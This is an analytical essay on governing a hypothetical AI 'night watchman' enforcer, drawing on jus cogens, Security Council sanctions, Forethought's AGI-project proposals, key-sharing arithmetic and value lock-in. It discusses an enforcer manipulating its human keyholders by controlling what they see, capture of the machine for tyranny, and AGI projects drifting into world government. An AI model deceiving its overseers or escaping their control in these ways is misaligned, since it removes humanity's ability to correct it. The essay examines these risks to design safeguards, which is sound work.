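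A European court ruled against him in 2005. It held that it could review the Council's decision only against jus cogens, and found no breach. Two years later Switzerland's highest court reached much the same result in the case of Youssef Nada, an elderly businessman on the same list. The Swiss court agreed that jus cogens "marks the limit of the obligation to apply resolutions", in a passage the Commission quotes, but found the sanctions stayed within that limit. Nada lived in Campione, an Italian enclave in Switzerland of less than two square kilometres, and Switzerland's travel ban kept him there for years.

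Kadi won his appeal in 2008 under European law, not jus cogens. *The Court annuls the Council regulation* (2008), the European Court of Justice's press release on the judgment, explains that European judges may review European measures that carry out Security Council resolutions. The regulation had violated Kadi's fundamental rights, including his right to be heard. *Joined Cases C-402/05P and C-415/05P, Yassin Abdullah Kadi* (2009), an article on the judgment, reads it as placing Europe's core rights above every international obligation, including those from the Security Council.

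The resolution itself stayed in force, and the European authorities soon put Kadi back on their own list with a short statement of reasons. But the Security Council needed European banks to enforce its sanctions, and in 2009 it created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal. In 2011 it decided that her recommendation to remove someone would take effect unless the whole committee disagreed or a member took the case to the Council. Kadi came off the UN list in October 2012, eleven years after he went on it.

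Peremptory norms would place only minimal limits on an enforcer. They would forbid it to commit genocide, but they would not help a scientist whose laboratory it had closed by mistake. The mandate would also need ordinary protections, such as the right to see the evidence and to get an independent review. Kadi got those protections because a European court could interrupt the sanctions, but nobody could do the same to an enforcer that carried out its own decisions.

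### Who objected to the limit

In statements to the Commission, several states, including Qatar and the Nordic countries, supported the idea that peremptory norms limit the Council. The United States warned against general pronouncements on the matter. The United Kingdom said that no state practice allows a government to refuse a binding resolution by alleging a breach of jus cogens. Russia feared that a misreading of the conclusion could undermine the Council's work.

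France made a similar objection after the Commission had finished its work. According to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 25th meeting* (2022), its delegate regretted that Conclusion 16 had been kept, because a state might use it to withdraw from a resolution based on its own opinion. Including France, four of the five permanent members had objected or urged caution.

They have an obvious interest in keeping the Council's power unlimited, but their objection is still a good one. If each government could decide for itself whether sanctions violated jus cogens, those under sanctions would be the first to decide that they did. Türkiye made the more basic point that a hierarchy of norms needs an authority able to establish it, and that such an authority exists only within national legal systems. The Commission's procedure partly answers this, but it is only a recommendation. Nobody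 has a general power to annul a Council resolution, and the ICJ could consider one only if the question arose in a case properly before it.

If an enforcer's mandate limits what the enforcer may do, the mandate should also name a body that can declare that the enforcer has broken a limit. That body should not be the enforcer or the governments that control it.

### No army and five vetoes

States can restrain the Security Council more easily by withholding troops than by going to court. The drafters of the UN Charter expected members to place troops permanently at the Council's disposal, but no state ever signed the necessary agreement. The Council therefore relies on governments to volunteer troops for both peacekeeping and invasions.

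States can also stop cooperating. In 1992 the Council banned flights to Libya because Libya would not hand over two suspects in the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, in Scotland. In June 1998 the Organisation of African Unity announced that its members would ignore the ban from September unless the United States and the United Kingdom accepted a trial in a neutral country. Both governments agreed to one in August. The African states could not annul the sanctions, but the flight ban depended on their airports refusing flights to and from Libya.

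The veto is the other practical check. Any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. This leaves the Council unable to restrain them or the allies they protect, as Russia's invasion of Ukraine showed, but it is also why few people fear that the Council will become a world dictatorship.

A veto protects only against new measures. The sanctions that the Security Council imposed on Iraq in 1990 had no end date, so lifting them required another resolution, which the United States or the United Kingdom could block. The main trade sanctions lasted until May 2003, by which time the two countries had occupied Iraq. An enforcer's founders could make the same mistake by requiring broad agreement to end an operation as well as to start one. Time limits would help, and so would requiring fewer governments to agree to end an operation than to start it.

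Neither the legal check nor the practical one would restrain the night watchman. Conclusion 16 releases states from a duty to obey, which matters because the Council can do nothing unless they obey. A machine that disabled a country's missiles would impose no obligation that Conclusion 16 could cancel. Governments also couldn't stop the machine by keeping their soldiers at home, because it would have its own drones.

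In the night-watchman proposal, the founding powers might supply the enforcer's forces at first, giving them some control for a while. But the enforcer could also earn money in the world economy to pay for its own improvement. UN members have often gained influence by paying their dues late, but this enforcer would eventually need nobody's contributions. One variant would keep a practical check on the enforcer by giving it no weapons and having it rely on diplomacy. It would be much less frightening, but it couldn't stop a government that ignored it.

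### From an AGI project to a world government

The enforcer might begin as an AGI project. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a scenario in which the first project to build AGI pulls so far ahead that it ends up governing the world, whether or not it planned to. The project has to choose whose instructions the AGI follows, and the obvious choice is to give its own board the final say, including on unclear cases and later changes to the instructions. Unless other countries acted quickly, that board would decide what happened to everyone. Nobody could force it to publish its models or hand them to elected leaders, though it might choose to.

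The argument applies only if AI advances quickly, the advance is concentrated, and the builders can control the system. Forethought considers a large acceleration fairly likely but calls its examples of what the project could do speculative.

Whether the project could become a world government also depends on who runs it. A company is the least likely to become one, because its own government has far more force and can monitor the company or take it over. A government project has no government above it, though foreign governments could threaten it with war or withhold parts for making chips. A group of governments would be harder to threaten, since together they would be stronger and might control the whole chip supply.

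Forethought nevertheless prefers a group, because the other members could resist one that turned authoritarian. That seems right for the members, but the project would have weaker external checks along with its better internal ones, so outsiders would have to rely on the members' good behaviour.

Forethought would also limit the group to democracies, partly because of the number of people they represent. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is an increase of eight powers of ten, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion adds only about one more. This may be a fair way to measure the variety of moral views represented, but it is little guide to how the group will treat people it doesn't represent. The British Parliament, for example, answered to millions of voters while it ruled India, whose people had no vote in it.

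Members would have fixed voting weights. If votes followed population, a country could gain power after AGI by rapidly creating new citizens, perhaps digital ones. Forethought admits that fixed weights could eventually become very unfair. The proposal would also offer outsiders large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty, since a frightened rival might steal the models or bomb the data centres.

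Forethought holds these recommendations weakly, claiming only that the risk of an accidental world government makes them more attractive, not that they are best overall. The argument shows that the first AGI's instructions could matter more than any treaty signed afterwards, but not that a world government of this kind is likely.

### Limits built into the machine

If nobody could restrain the enforcer from outside, its founders would have to build the restraints in before switching it on. The night-watchman proposal relies first on a jointly agreed specification and on training that rival powers can inspect. It calls complete trust among the powers doubtful, but suggests that a process they mostly trusted might be realistic.

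Inspection at the start covers only the first version. The enforcer is supposed to keep improving itself, so within a few years the world would depend on a system the founders had never inspected. The specification should therefore require outside approval of each major new version, even though human inspectors would understand each one less than the last. One commenter doubted that a politically neutral enforcer was possible even at the start. Experiments have found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can change how it behaves in general, so training a machine to keep the peace would probably give it other values too.

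The specification would also be unclear in places. The researcher suggests that a panel of people, perhaps with AI advisers, could settle its meaning, much as courts interpret laws. Another suggestion is that the enforcer simulate such a panel and follow its predicted verdict. A real panel seems much better, because an enforcer that misunderstood its limits might well misjudge how the panel would read them, and there would be no actual panelists to appeal to.

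The researcher also suggests splitting the enforcer into three systems. One would decide what to do, another would check that the decision was within the mandate, and a third would act. This resembles the separation of powers in the US government, where Congress and the courts can check a president partly because they are run by different people with different careers and loyalties. But three copies of one model would have the same blind spots, so the reviewing system should come from different developers, preferably in a rival country.

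Enforcement could also be divided by subject, with one system for biological threats and another for dangerous AI. A system that could detect viruses but had no army would be of little use in a coup. But someone has to coordinate the systems, and the coordinator might become the real enforcer.

Surveillance needs its own limits. A human inspector who searches a lab for a virus may also learn the lab's trade secrets, and cannot forget them. A commenter on the night-watchman proposal pointed out that the operators of an AI inspector could erase everything from its memory except its report on the virus. Another replied that people would have little reason to believe a promise to do this, and that a government with the power to search everywhere would be tempted to use it for other purposes. Erasure would help only if outsiders could verify it.

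If the United States and China could not agree on one machine, each could build its own. In the researcher's example, the Chinese night watchman would oversee the United States and its allies, and the American one would oversee everyone else. Each power would again face a strong outside check, but the danger of war could also return. If China attacked Taiwan, the American system might try to stop the attack while the Chinese system tried to stop the American one. Brazil would also live under an American machine it had no part in choosing.

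### Six keys out of nine

The remaining option is to make several governments agree before anyone can use the machine. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) sketches a version of this for AGI development in general. Nine founding members would run the project: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. If technically feasible, the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) would be encrypted. Each member would hold part of the key, and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock the weights.

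The United States would have 52% of the votes and could take most decisions alone. Decisions such as releasing a model's weights or changing its basic instructions would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and the rest in the other founder countries, and every founder's leadership would have access to kill switches. The keys and switches are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project after it has built AGI.

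Forethought's series on the subject says that the other members would influence only a few decisions, because the United States would otherwise be unlikely to join. They could block the United States on decisions that need a two-thirds majority, but they could never outvote it, because together they would have less than half the votes. Forethought calls the choice of founders "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control.

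Encryption also protects the model only until the founders unlock it to run it. Whoever controls the computers could then try to keep a copy or leave the model running, so the key would control only the first use. For an enforcer, the founders should require fresh approval for each serious act, or at least for each irreversible one.

### Five keyholders who each make mistakes

How many approvals to require is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five governments each hold a key and must decide whether the enforcer may destroy a laboratory. Each has a one-in-ten chance of judging wrongly, whether the strike would be rightful or wrongful, and their mistakes are independent.

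If all five must approve, a wrongful strike goes ahead only when all five are wrong, but a single mistake blocks a rightful one:

- wrongful strike approved: 0.1^5 = 0.00001, or once in 100,000
- rightful strike blocked: 1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41, or 41% of the time

If three approvals are enough, it takes at least three mistakes to cause either error. There are ten ways for exactly three of the five to be wrong, five ways for four and one way for all five:

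- either error: (10 × 0.1^3 × 0.9^2) + (5 × 0.1^4 × 0.9) + 0.1^5 ≈ 0.0086, or about 0.9%

| Approvals needed | Wrongful strike approved | Rightful strike blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The best rule depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose the enforcer's monitors have flagged ten forbidden laboratories and a hundred lawful ones. If three approvals are enough, the keyholders would on average destroy about one lawful laboratory and spare about 0.1 forbidden ones. Under unanimity, they would almost certainly destroy no lawful laboratories but would spare about four forbidden ones. That would be disastrous if spared laboratories could go back to work. If they stayed paused while inspectors checked them again, the founders could accept a very strict rule for destruction.

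Adding keyholders reduces both errors. If a six-of-nine rule like Forethought's governed such strikes, nine equally fallible and independent keyholders would approve a wrongful strike about once in 16,000 cases and block a rightful one about 0.8% of the time. A three-of-five rule would block rightful strikes slightly more often and approve wrongful ones more than a hundred times as often.

But governments' mistakes about themselves are not random. If China held one of five keys, it would presumably never approve a strike on its own laboratory, so requiring unanimity would give each keyholder a veto. Under a three-of-five rule, the other four would still approve a rightful strike on China about 95% of the time. If one of them was an ally that always sided with China, the chance of approval would fall to 73%. The founders should therefore exclude the target's government from the vote but preserve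 its right to present evidence.

### When all five read the same report

The low error rates depend on the keyholders' mistakes being independent. If all five governments rely entirely on one AI system for their facts, and that system is wrong one time in ten, they all make the same mistakes. They then approve 10% of wrongful strikes and block 10% of rightful ones, whether the rule requires three approvals or five.

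Even a small shared error removes most of the protection that comes from requiring all five keyholders to agree. Suppose the AI misleads all five in only 1% of cases, and they otherwise judge independently as before. Under unanimity, wrongful strikes would go ahead about once in 100 cases instead of once in 100,000. Adding twenty more keyholders would not bring the rate much below 1%.

The nine founders in Forethought's plan already have a version of this problem. The five English-speaking ones belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance, which is partly why Forethought chose them. If shared intelligence misled all five at once one time in ten, while the other four still erred independently, the nine would approve about 3.4% of wrongful strikes and block 10% of rightful ones. They would approve wrongful strikes more than 500 times as often as nine governments that all erred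 independently.

The enforcer itself would be the worst source of facts. It would have far more information than any government, so the keyholders would be tempted to rely on it. The enforcer could then get every keyholder to approve a strike by choosing what to show them. At least some keyholders need their own satellites and inspectors, and AI systems that the enforcer did not build or train. They should also test one another by occasionally submitting cases with known answers, much as airport security staff are tested with fake bombs in luggage.

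### A tyranny in waiting

Many people would reject any such enforcer, no matter how many governments held its keys. A commenter on the night-watchman proposal wrote that a global body with a monopoly on violence is "alarmingly close to global authoritarianism". It would have to watch everyone, control AI training and restrict access to space just to keep its position. Another commenter didn't see how it could be in charge of the world and also leave people alone.

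The suspicion is reasonable. People who want to seize absolute power usually have to persuade soldiers, police officers and officials to obey them, and some refuse. Whoever captured the enforcer would only have to change the instructions of a machine that already had the weapons and the surveillance. The narrow mandate limits what the enforcer is supposed to do, but an enforcer powerful enough to stop any invasion could also carry one out.

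Another commenter noted that powerful governments have rarely let impartial judges decide matters that affect them, even though such judges were available. The United States, for example, withdrew from the case Nicaragua brought against it at the International Court of Justice, and in 1986 it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance with the court's judgment. A great power would be no more willing to accept a ruling against it from an incorruptible machine than from an impartial human judge.

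Defenders of the proposal reply that keeping today's balance of power may not be an option. In the researcher's scenario, several countries are racing to build superintelligence. One may win and rule without any agreed limits, or a country that is losing may start a nuclear war to prevent that. Compared with those outcomes, a machine with a public mandate and several keyholders looks attractive. Forethought defends the large American share in its own plan on similar grounds, since it thinks American domination is the most likely alternative.

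The reply is strong if the race is real and nobody can stop it. But every competitor in the race can give the same reply, including a government that wants to rule the world and claims, perhaps sincerely, that its rival would rule it worse. The reply also leaves out that frightened governments might agree to build no superintelligence at all. If that is still possible, the enforcer has to be better than a ban, and comparing it only with war or dictatorship makes it too easy to justify.

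Even where the reply succeeds, it justifies only an enforcer that is clearly more restrained than the winner would have been. A three-part machine built by one company for one government, with every key in the same capital, would itself be the unrestrained winner. The builders could show that their machine was different by giving their rivals keys, inspection rights and working kill switches before turning it on. The rivals would have no way to enforce a promise to do this afterwards.

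## How the list can be changed

An enforcer's design, including its list of prohibitions, would reflect what a few governments believed when it was built. Peremptory norms can in principle change, though lawyers disagree about how. States usually change unwritten law by breaking it and seeing who objects, but they could not do this if a machine prevented every breach.

### New norms and old ones

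Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, only a later peremptory norm can modify an existing one. Under Article 64, a new peremptory norm ends any existing treaty that conflicts with it. According to the International Law Commission, the parties may keep rights they had already gained under the treaty only if keeping them does not violate the new norm.

The Saramaka agreement in *Aloeboetoe* shows how a new peremptory norm affects an older agreement. The Dutch made the agreement in 1762, when international law did not forbid slavery, so the Inter-American Court judged it against *jus cogens superveniens*, a peremptory norm that emerged later. If the agreement had been a treaty, a planter who took back an escaped slave in 1770 would have broken no international law at the time. But once the ban emerged, nobody could have justified continuing to hold that person on the ground that the agreement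 was older than the ban.

Removing or narrowing a norm is harder, because its replacement must also be peremptory. Suppose most governments came to think a state may invade a neighbour to stop a genocide. If the existing ban on force covers such invasions, a treaty allowing them would be void from the start unless states as a whole also accepted the new rule as peremptory.

### Changing a rule by breaking it

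Ordinary custom is easier to change than a peremptory norm. Around 1900 the leading naval powers held that a country controlled the sea only to three nautical miles from its coast. Governments that wanted more fish or more security claimed wider zones. Some neighbours protested, others made similar claims, and in 1982 the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea set the limit at twelve nautical miles. Many of the early claims were arguably illegal, but the new rule grew out of them. Tladi points out in *Between Stability and Responsiveness in International Law* that a treaty in which two states depart from a general rule is also state practice, so enough such treaties can change the rule for everyone.

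A treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm is void, and a conflicting custom never comes into existence. Read literally, this rule would make the norm permanent, because every step towards a replacement is invalid until the replacement exists.

NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo shows how hard it is to create an exception to the ban on the use of force. The Security Council had not authorised the bombing, and some governments and lawyers argued that international law now included a right of humanitarian intervention. The next year the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, rejected any such right. Tladi doubts that the exception meets even the ordinary test for customary law, and says that the ban's peremptory status is a further hurdle.

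He approves of that high threshold when governments want more freedom to use force. But he thinks it also keeps out norms that deserve peremptory status, such as the ban on gender discrimination, while the ban on piracy has that status mainly for historical reasons.

### How lawyers answer the puzzle

The Commission says that its conclusions do not address modification, but its commentary says modification is possible in principle, though the threshold is "very high". The commentary avoids circularity by having states adopt the new practice as law and, "at the same time", accept it as peremptory. This is logically sound but hard to picture, because a very large majority of governments would have to change their minds together, and none could lawfully act first. According to Tladi, some members of the Commission thought that peremptory norms could not be modified at all.

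In its 1960s work on the law of treaties, the Commission expected peremptory norms to change through a treaty that most states joined. Kleinlein's *Change of Peremptory Norms of General International Law (Jus Cogens)* reports the argument that such a treaty would itself show that states wanted to replace the old rule. A treaty seems the most workable method, since it produces a text and a list of the states that agreed to it.

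Kleinlein also describes two routes that Article 53 may not restrict. States could stop accepting a norm as peremptory without replacing it. If a norm needs a very large and representative majority to stay peremptory, it might also lose that status when a single large region turned against it, which would make it easier to end than to create. He thinks the fundamental values behind the norms make this unlikely.

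The other way to change the list is to reinterpret a norm already on it. During its "War on Terror" the United States tried to raise the level of suffering that counts as torture and to require a specific intent to cause it, so that it could argue that hurting a prisoner to save lives was never torture. The ban would have kept its wording but covered less. Kleinlein proposes a presumption against both formal change and reinterpretation, but leaves open how a court would apply it.

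Sometimes a major shock changes the list. Tladi's *Grotian moments and peremptory norms of general international law* distinguishes two meanings of "Grotian moment", a term named after the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius. It can mean an event that speeds up ordinary law-making, or an event so significant that the law changes without going through all the usual steps. The Second World War at least sped up the development of the bans on aggression and genocide.

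### When nobody can go first

If the enforcer prevented every breach, the list could change only through the written amendment procedure. States would have no new practice to build on. The enforcer would still apply a prohibition even if every government announced that it no longer accepted the rule. A government could argue for a new interpretation but could not act on it. Even a treaty signed by all 193 UN members would change nothing unless the mandate required the enforcer to obey it.

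For the ban on torture, this might be an improvement, since governments could no longer weaken it by hurting prisoners and calling the practice something else. But illegal acts have also improved the law. In 1845 Britain authorised its navy to seize Brazilian slave ships, which Brazil regarded as a violation of its sovereignty. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian ports to seize the ships, and within months Brazil passed an effective law against importing slaves. An enforcer that protected sovereign states from attack would have stopped the British warships, but it would have let the slave ships sail unless someone had already put the slave trade on its list.

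### A mandate from 1900

Suppose an unbeatable enforcer had been available in 1900 to Britain, France, Germany, Russia, Austria-Hungary, Italy, the United States and Japan. That summer all eight sent troops to China to crush the Boxer uprising, so they could cooperate when they wanted to. Their mandate might have prohibited:

- attacks by one great power on another's territory, including its colonies;
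- piracy;
- the slave trade;
- the supply of modern firearms to Africans;
- shells designed to spread poison gas.

The first item, a promise not to attack each other, is generous to the powers, since international law in 1900 let states go to war and keep what they conquered. But without some such promise, they would have had little reason to build the machine. The ban on gas shells comes from the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. The items on slave trading and firearms come from the Brussels Act of 1890, an anti-slavery treaty that also barred most modern guns, except those of colonial forces, from a belt of Africa between the Sahara and what is now Zimbabwe.

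| Subject | Law in 1900 | Main later change |
|---|---|---|
| Conquest | A state could wage war and annex territory | Pact against war, 1928; UN Charter, 1945 |
| Colonial rule | Lawful, and colonised peoples had no right to independence | UN declaration on colonial independence, 1960 |
| Racial equality | No general rule against discrimination | UN convention on racial discrimination, 1965 |
| Slavery | Treaties banned the trade but not slavery itself | Slavery Convention, 1926 |

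Only two of the eight norms in the Commission's annex, the basic rules of war and the ban on slavery, had even a partial equivalent in 1900.

The enforcer would have stopped the German army from marching on France in 1914 and perhaps prevented both world wars, which killed tens of millions of people. Someone who cared only about the number of violent deaths might well choose the 1900 mandate over what actually happened.

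Poland, though, would have had no state for the enforcer to protect, because Germany, Russia and Austria-Hungary had divided it among themselves. The enforcer would have confiscated rifles from Africans but left colonial armies with theirs. From 1904 German troops killed most of the Herero people in what is now Namibia. The mandate contained no ban on genocide, and the drafters would have called the killing an internal German matter. Later, the enforcer might have treated foreign weapons for rebels in Algeria or Vietnam as an attack on France.

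Under the list, Britain could still have left India, and peaceful protest could still have pressed it to leave. But without two world wars, the empires would have been richer and better able to keep control, and armed revolt, the colonies' last resort, would have been hopeless.

The powers could have amended the mandate, but events suggest that they would have been slow to do so. In 1919 Japan proposed a clause on racial equality for the founding treaty of the League of Nations. Eleven of the drafting commission's seventeen members voted for it, but President Wilson, the chair, ruled that it needed unanimity. When the UN General Assembly called for an end to colonialism in 1960, 89 states voted in favour and none against, but Britain, France and the United States abstained. By then, newly independent states could also shape the law. When AALCO, a legal organisation of Asian and African governments,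 considered which agreements should be void, it discussed treaties setting up colonial regimes alongside treaties planning wars of aggression. In 1900 most of their peoples had no government that could have attended a conference.

### Powers that need nobody's permission to refuse

The night-watchman proposal would require a consensus of the world's major powers to change the enforcer's duties or retire it. The researcher does not want the mandate to name those powers, because the United States and China might not matter much in 10 or 100 years. He compares naming them to having an old treaty that still gave the Vatican significant power today, a comparison he credits to a colleague.

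The UN Charter still lists the Republic of China and the Soviet Union among the permanent members of the Security Council. Diplomats read those names as the People's Republic of China and Russia, but a machine might read them literally.

If the major powers aren't named, someone has to decide which countries qualify. Military strength would be an odd measure in a world where no army can beat the enforcer. Population is easy to manipulate if countries can create digital citizens. If the enforcer decided, it would be choosing the people who could switch it off. A formula based on economic size, recalculated every ten years, would be less bad, though it would favour whoever had gained most from the existing rules.

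Consensus also gives every major power a veto. In 1900, Britain ruled about a quarter of the world's people and would have had no reason to discuss the first item on the list. By contrast, peremptory status depends on acceptance rather than practice, which Kleinlein notes increases the influence of states with little capacity to act. An amendment rule should copy this by giving weaker states a real share of the votes.

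Forethought prefers an explicitly interim arrangement, with a binding agreement to renegotiate after a set number of years. It expects people to design a better government once they have had more time to think and have AI to help them. Its model is Intelsat, the organisation that ran the first global system of communications satellites.

Intelsat began in August 1964 under an interim agreement. Comsat, the company that represented the United States, had 61% of the votes. Later members could together take at most 17% of the votes from the existing ones, so Comsat's share could not fall below about 50.6%. The agreement called for a conference on permanent terms in 1969 and aimed to have them in force by January 1970. The conference opened on time in Washington but took until May 1971 to agree on a text, which came into force in February 1973, three years late. Under the new terms, no member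 could cast more than 40% of the votes on the board, and an international staff gradually took over management from Comsat.

The United States, the strongest member, gave up its majority although no deadline forced it to. The interim terms remained in force until new ones replaced them, and the new ones needed the support of members holding two-thirds of the shares, so the United States could have blocked them indefinitely. A likely reason it did not is that it wanted a single worldwide system. A satellite link needs a ground station at each end, and other governments could refuse to connect or build their own system. The owners of an enforcer that could act without anyone's help would have no such reason to compromise.

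### What happens if the talks fail

A commenter on the night-watchman proposal argued that any negotiated exit would depend on what happens if negotiations fail. Today the last resort is war, but the enforcer would prohibit it. The commenter thought existing property rights might serve as the fallback on Earth, but saw no obvious equivalent for unclaimed resources in space.

An invented example shows how much the fallback matters. Say the leading power has 52% of the votes under the interim terms, and its share of the benefits is the same. The whole arrangement is worth 100 points, so its share is worth 52. The new terms would give it 40%. If the new arrangement is worth *V* points in total and the power expects *D* points if talks fail, it should agree only if:

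- 0.4*V* > *D*, so *V* > 2.5*D*

| If talks fail | Leading power expects | New arrangement must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| Interim terms continue | 52 | 130 |
| Everything lapses, and it fears the scramble | 30 | 75 |
| Everything lapses, and it expects to win | 70 | 175 |
| Prohibitions continue, but its extra votes lapse | 20 | 50 |

If the old terms continue, the leading power gains from signing new ones only if they are at least 30% more valuable. A general expiry date works against a frightened power but fails badly against a confident one, which can wait for the enforcer to switch off and then take what it wants.

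The last row describes the best design. Prohibitions on invasions and engineered pandemics should continue if talks fail, but extra votes, vetoes and exemptions should end on a fixed date unless the other parties agree to renew them. A government that benefits from a privilege would then have to ask for its renewal, so stalling would not help it.

The US Constitution similarly barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and no amendment could change that. A ban took effect on 1 January 1808, as soon as the protection expired. The Constitution also guarantees every state an equal vote in the Senate, with no expiry date, and no amendment can take that away without the state's consent.

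Expiry dates work badly for prohibitions. At The Hague in 1899, states banned dropping explosives from balloons, but only for five years. In 1907 they tried to renew the ban until the end of a third peace conference. France, Germany, Russia and Japan did not sign, and the First World War broke out before the conference could meet. By then aircraft had become useful, so the states that mattered most had lost interest in a ban.

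The parties should agree on expiry dates before anyone knows who will benefit from them. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* argues that some bargains work like insurance, which people must buy before they know the outcome. While neither the United States nor China knows which of them would come out ahead, both may prefer a promise to share power. Once they know, the winner has nothing to gain from it. The essay proposes safeguards for such early deals, including limits on how much of the future anyone can stake and ways to void bargains that were clearly misconceived when people made them. One reader objected that stronger parties often break their promises. An enforcer could hold them to a promise to share power, provided that they do not control the enforcer.

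### How long a machine could keep its word

Even the most rigid human institutions have eventually changed. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) lists several causes: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, and technological or social changes that favour new values. It argues that AGI could make it possible to overcome such causes, and that an institution built on AGI could keep pursuing the same goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

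The argument has three steps. First, digital storage can preserve a detailed description of an institution's goals without losing anything, because computers can keep many copies and correct errors. AI systems that do not age could then carry out those goals and check one another for drift. Finally, an institution with enough power could protect itself from disasters, rebels and rivals.

Finnveden and colleagues claim that this would be technically feasible, not that it will happen or would be good. Their argument requires that someone can build AGI and make it faithfully pursue chosen goals, and that no outsider is strong enough to stop it. A night watchman that worked as intended would meet all of these conditions, so the argument applies to it especially strongly.

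An enforcer could preserve the meaning of its prohibitions as well as their wording by keeping an untouched copy of its first version and asking that copy to settle hard cases. Preserving the wording alone might not be enough, since governments have reinterpreted "torture" without changing the text. Under the 1900 mandate, the colonial powers' machine would be asked forever whether Algerians were a people with a right to their own state.

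Before the 2022 paper appeared, Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* called its own earlier discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. The 2022 paper supplied one, but nobody can test a claim about millions of years. The exact figure hardly matters for an enforcer's founders, because a list that lasted two centuries would outlive everyone who had agreed to it.

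*What is lock-in?* reports Riedel's definition, under which values are locked in if an AGI singleton holds them and they do not change. A night watchman with an unamendable mandate would fit that definition even if the mandate were only a page long. The researcher replies that the night watchman's role would be too limited to lock in much. But the 1900 mandate was also limited, with only five items, and it would have helped to keep half the world under colonial rule.

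### When amendment is too easy

Kolt expects AI to make legal doctrine more centralised and brittle, but also more malleable in the hands of AI agents. An easily amended mandate would be too malleable, because anyone who briefly controlled the amendment procedure could direct the enforcer against their enemies.

Germany's Enabling Act of March 1933 shows that supermajority requirements and expiry dates can both fail as safeguards. The Act let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, even laws that departed from the constitution, so it needed a two-thirds majority. The Nazis got one after arresting or driving away the Communist deputies and surrounding the others with armed men. The Act was due to expire after four years, but by 1937 every deputy owed his seat to the Nazis, and parliament renewed it.

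An expiry date protects people only if those who vote on the renewal are still free to refuse. The fixed voting weights in Forethought's plan guard against a less visible kind of capture, in which a country gains votes by adding digital citizens. If votes followed population, a country that started with 5% of the population and had digital citizens whose number doubled every month would have half the votes in a little over four months.

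Delay is a better defence than a very high threshold. Sweden's parliament has to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with an election in between. An enforcer's founders could require two votes ten years apart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hostile coalition has a 2% chance each year of winning enough votes for an amendment. If one vote is enough, the coalition has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty years. If it must win again ten years later, and only one such coalition in five lasts that long, the chance falls to about 18%.

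Retiring the enforcer should also take ten years. Otherwise, a government planning an invasion would begin by voting to switch it off. Its neighbours would need the ten years to rebuild their armies.

The delay would also postpone good amendments. If the General Assembly's 1960 vote against colonialism had been the first of two required votes, people in the remaining colonies would have waited until 1970 for the enforcer to recognise their right to independence. That would be a serious harm, but a coalition that captured the enforcer might keep control of it permanently.
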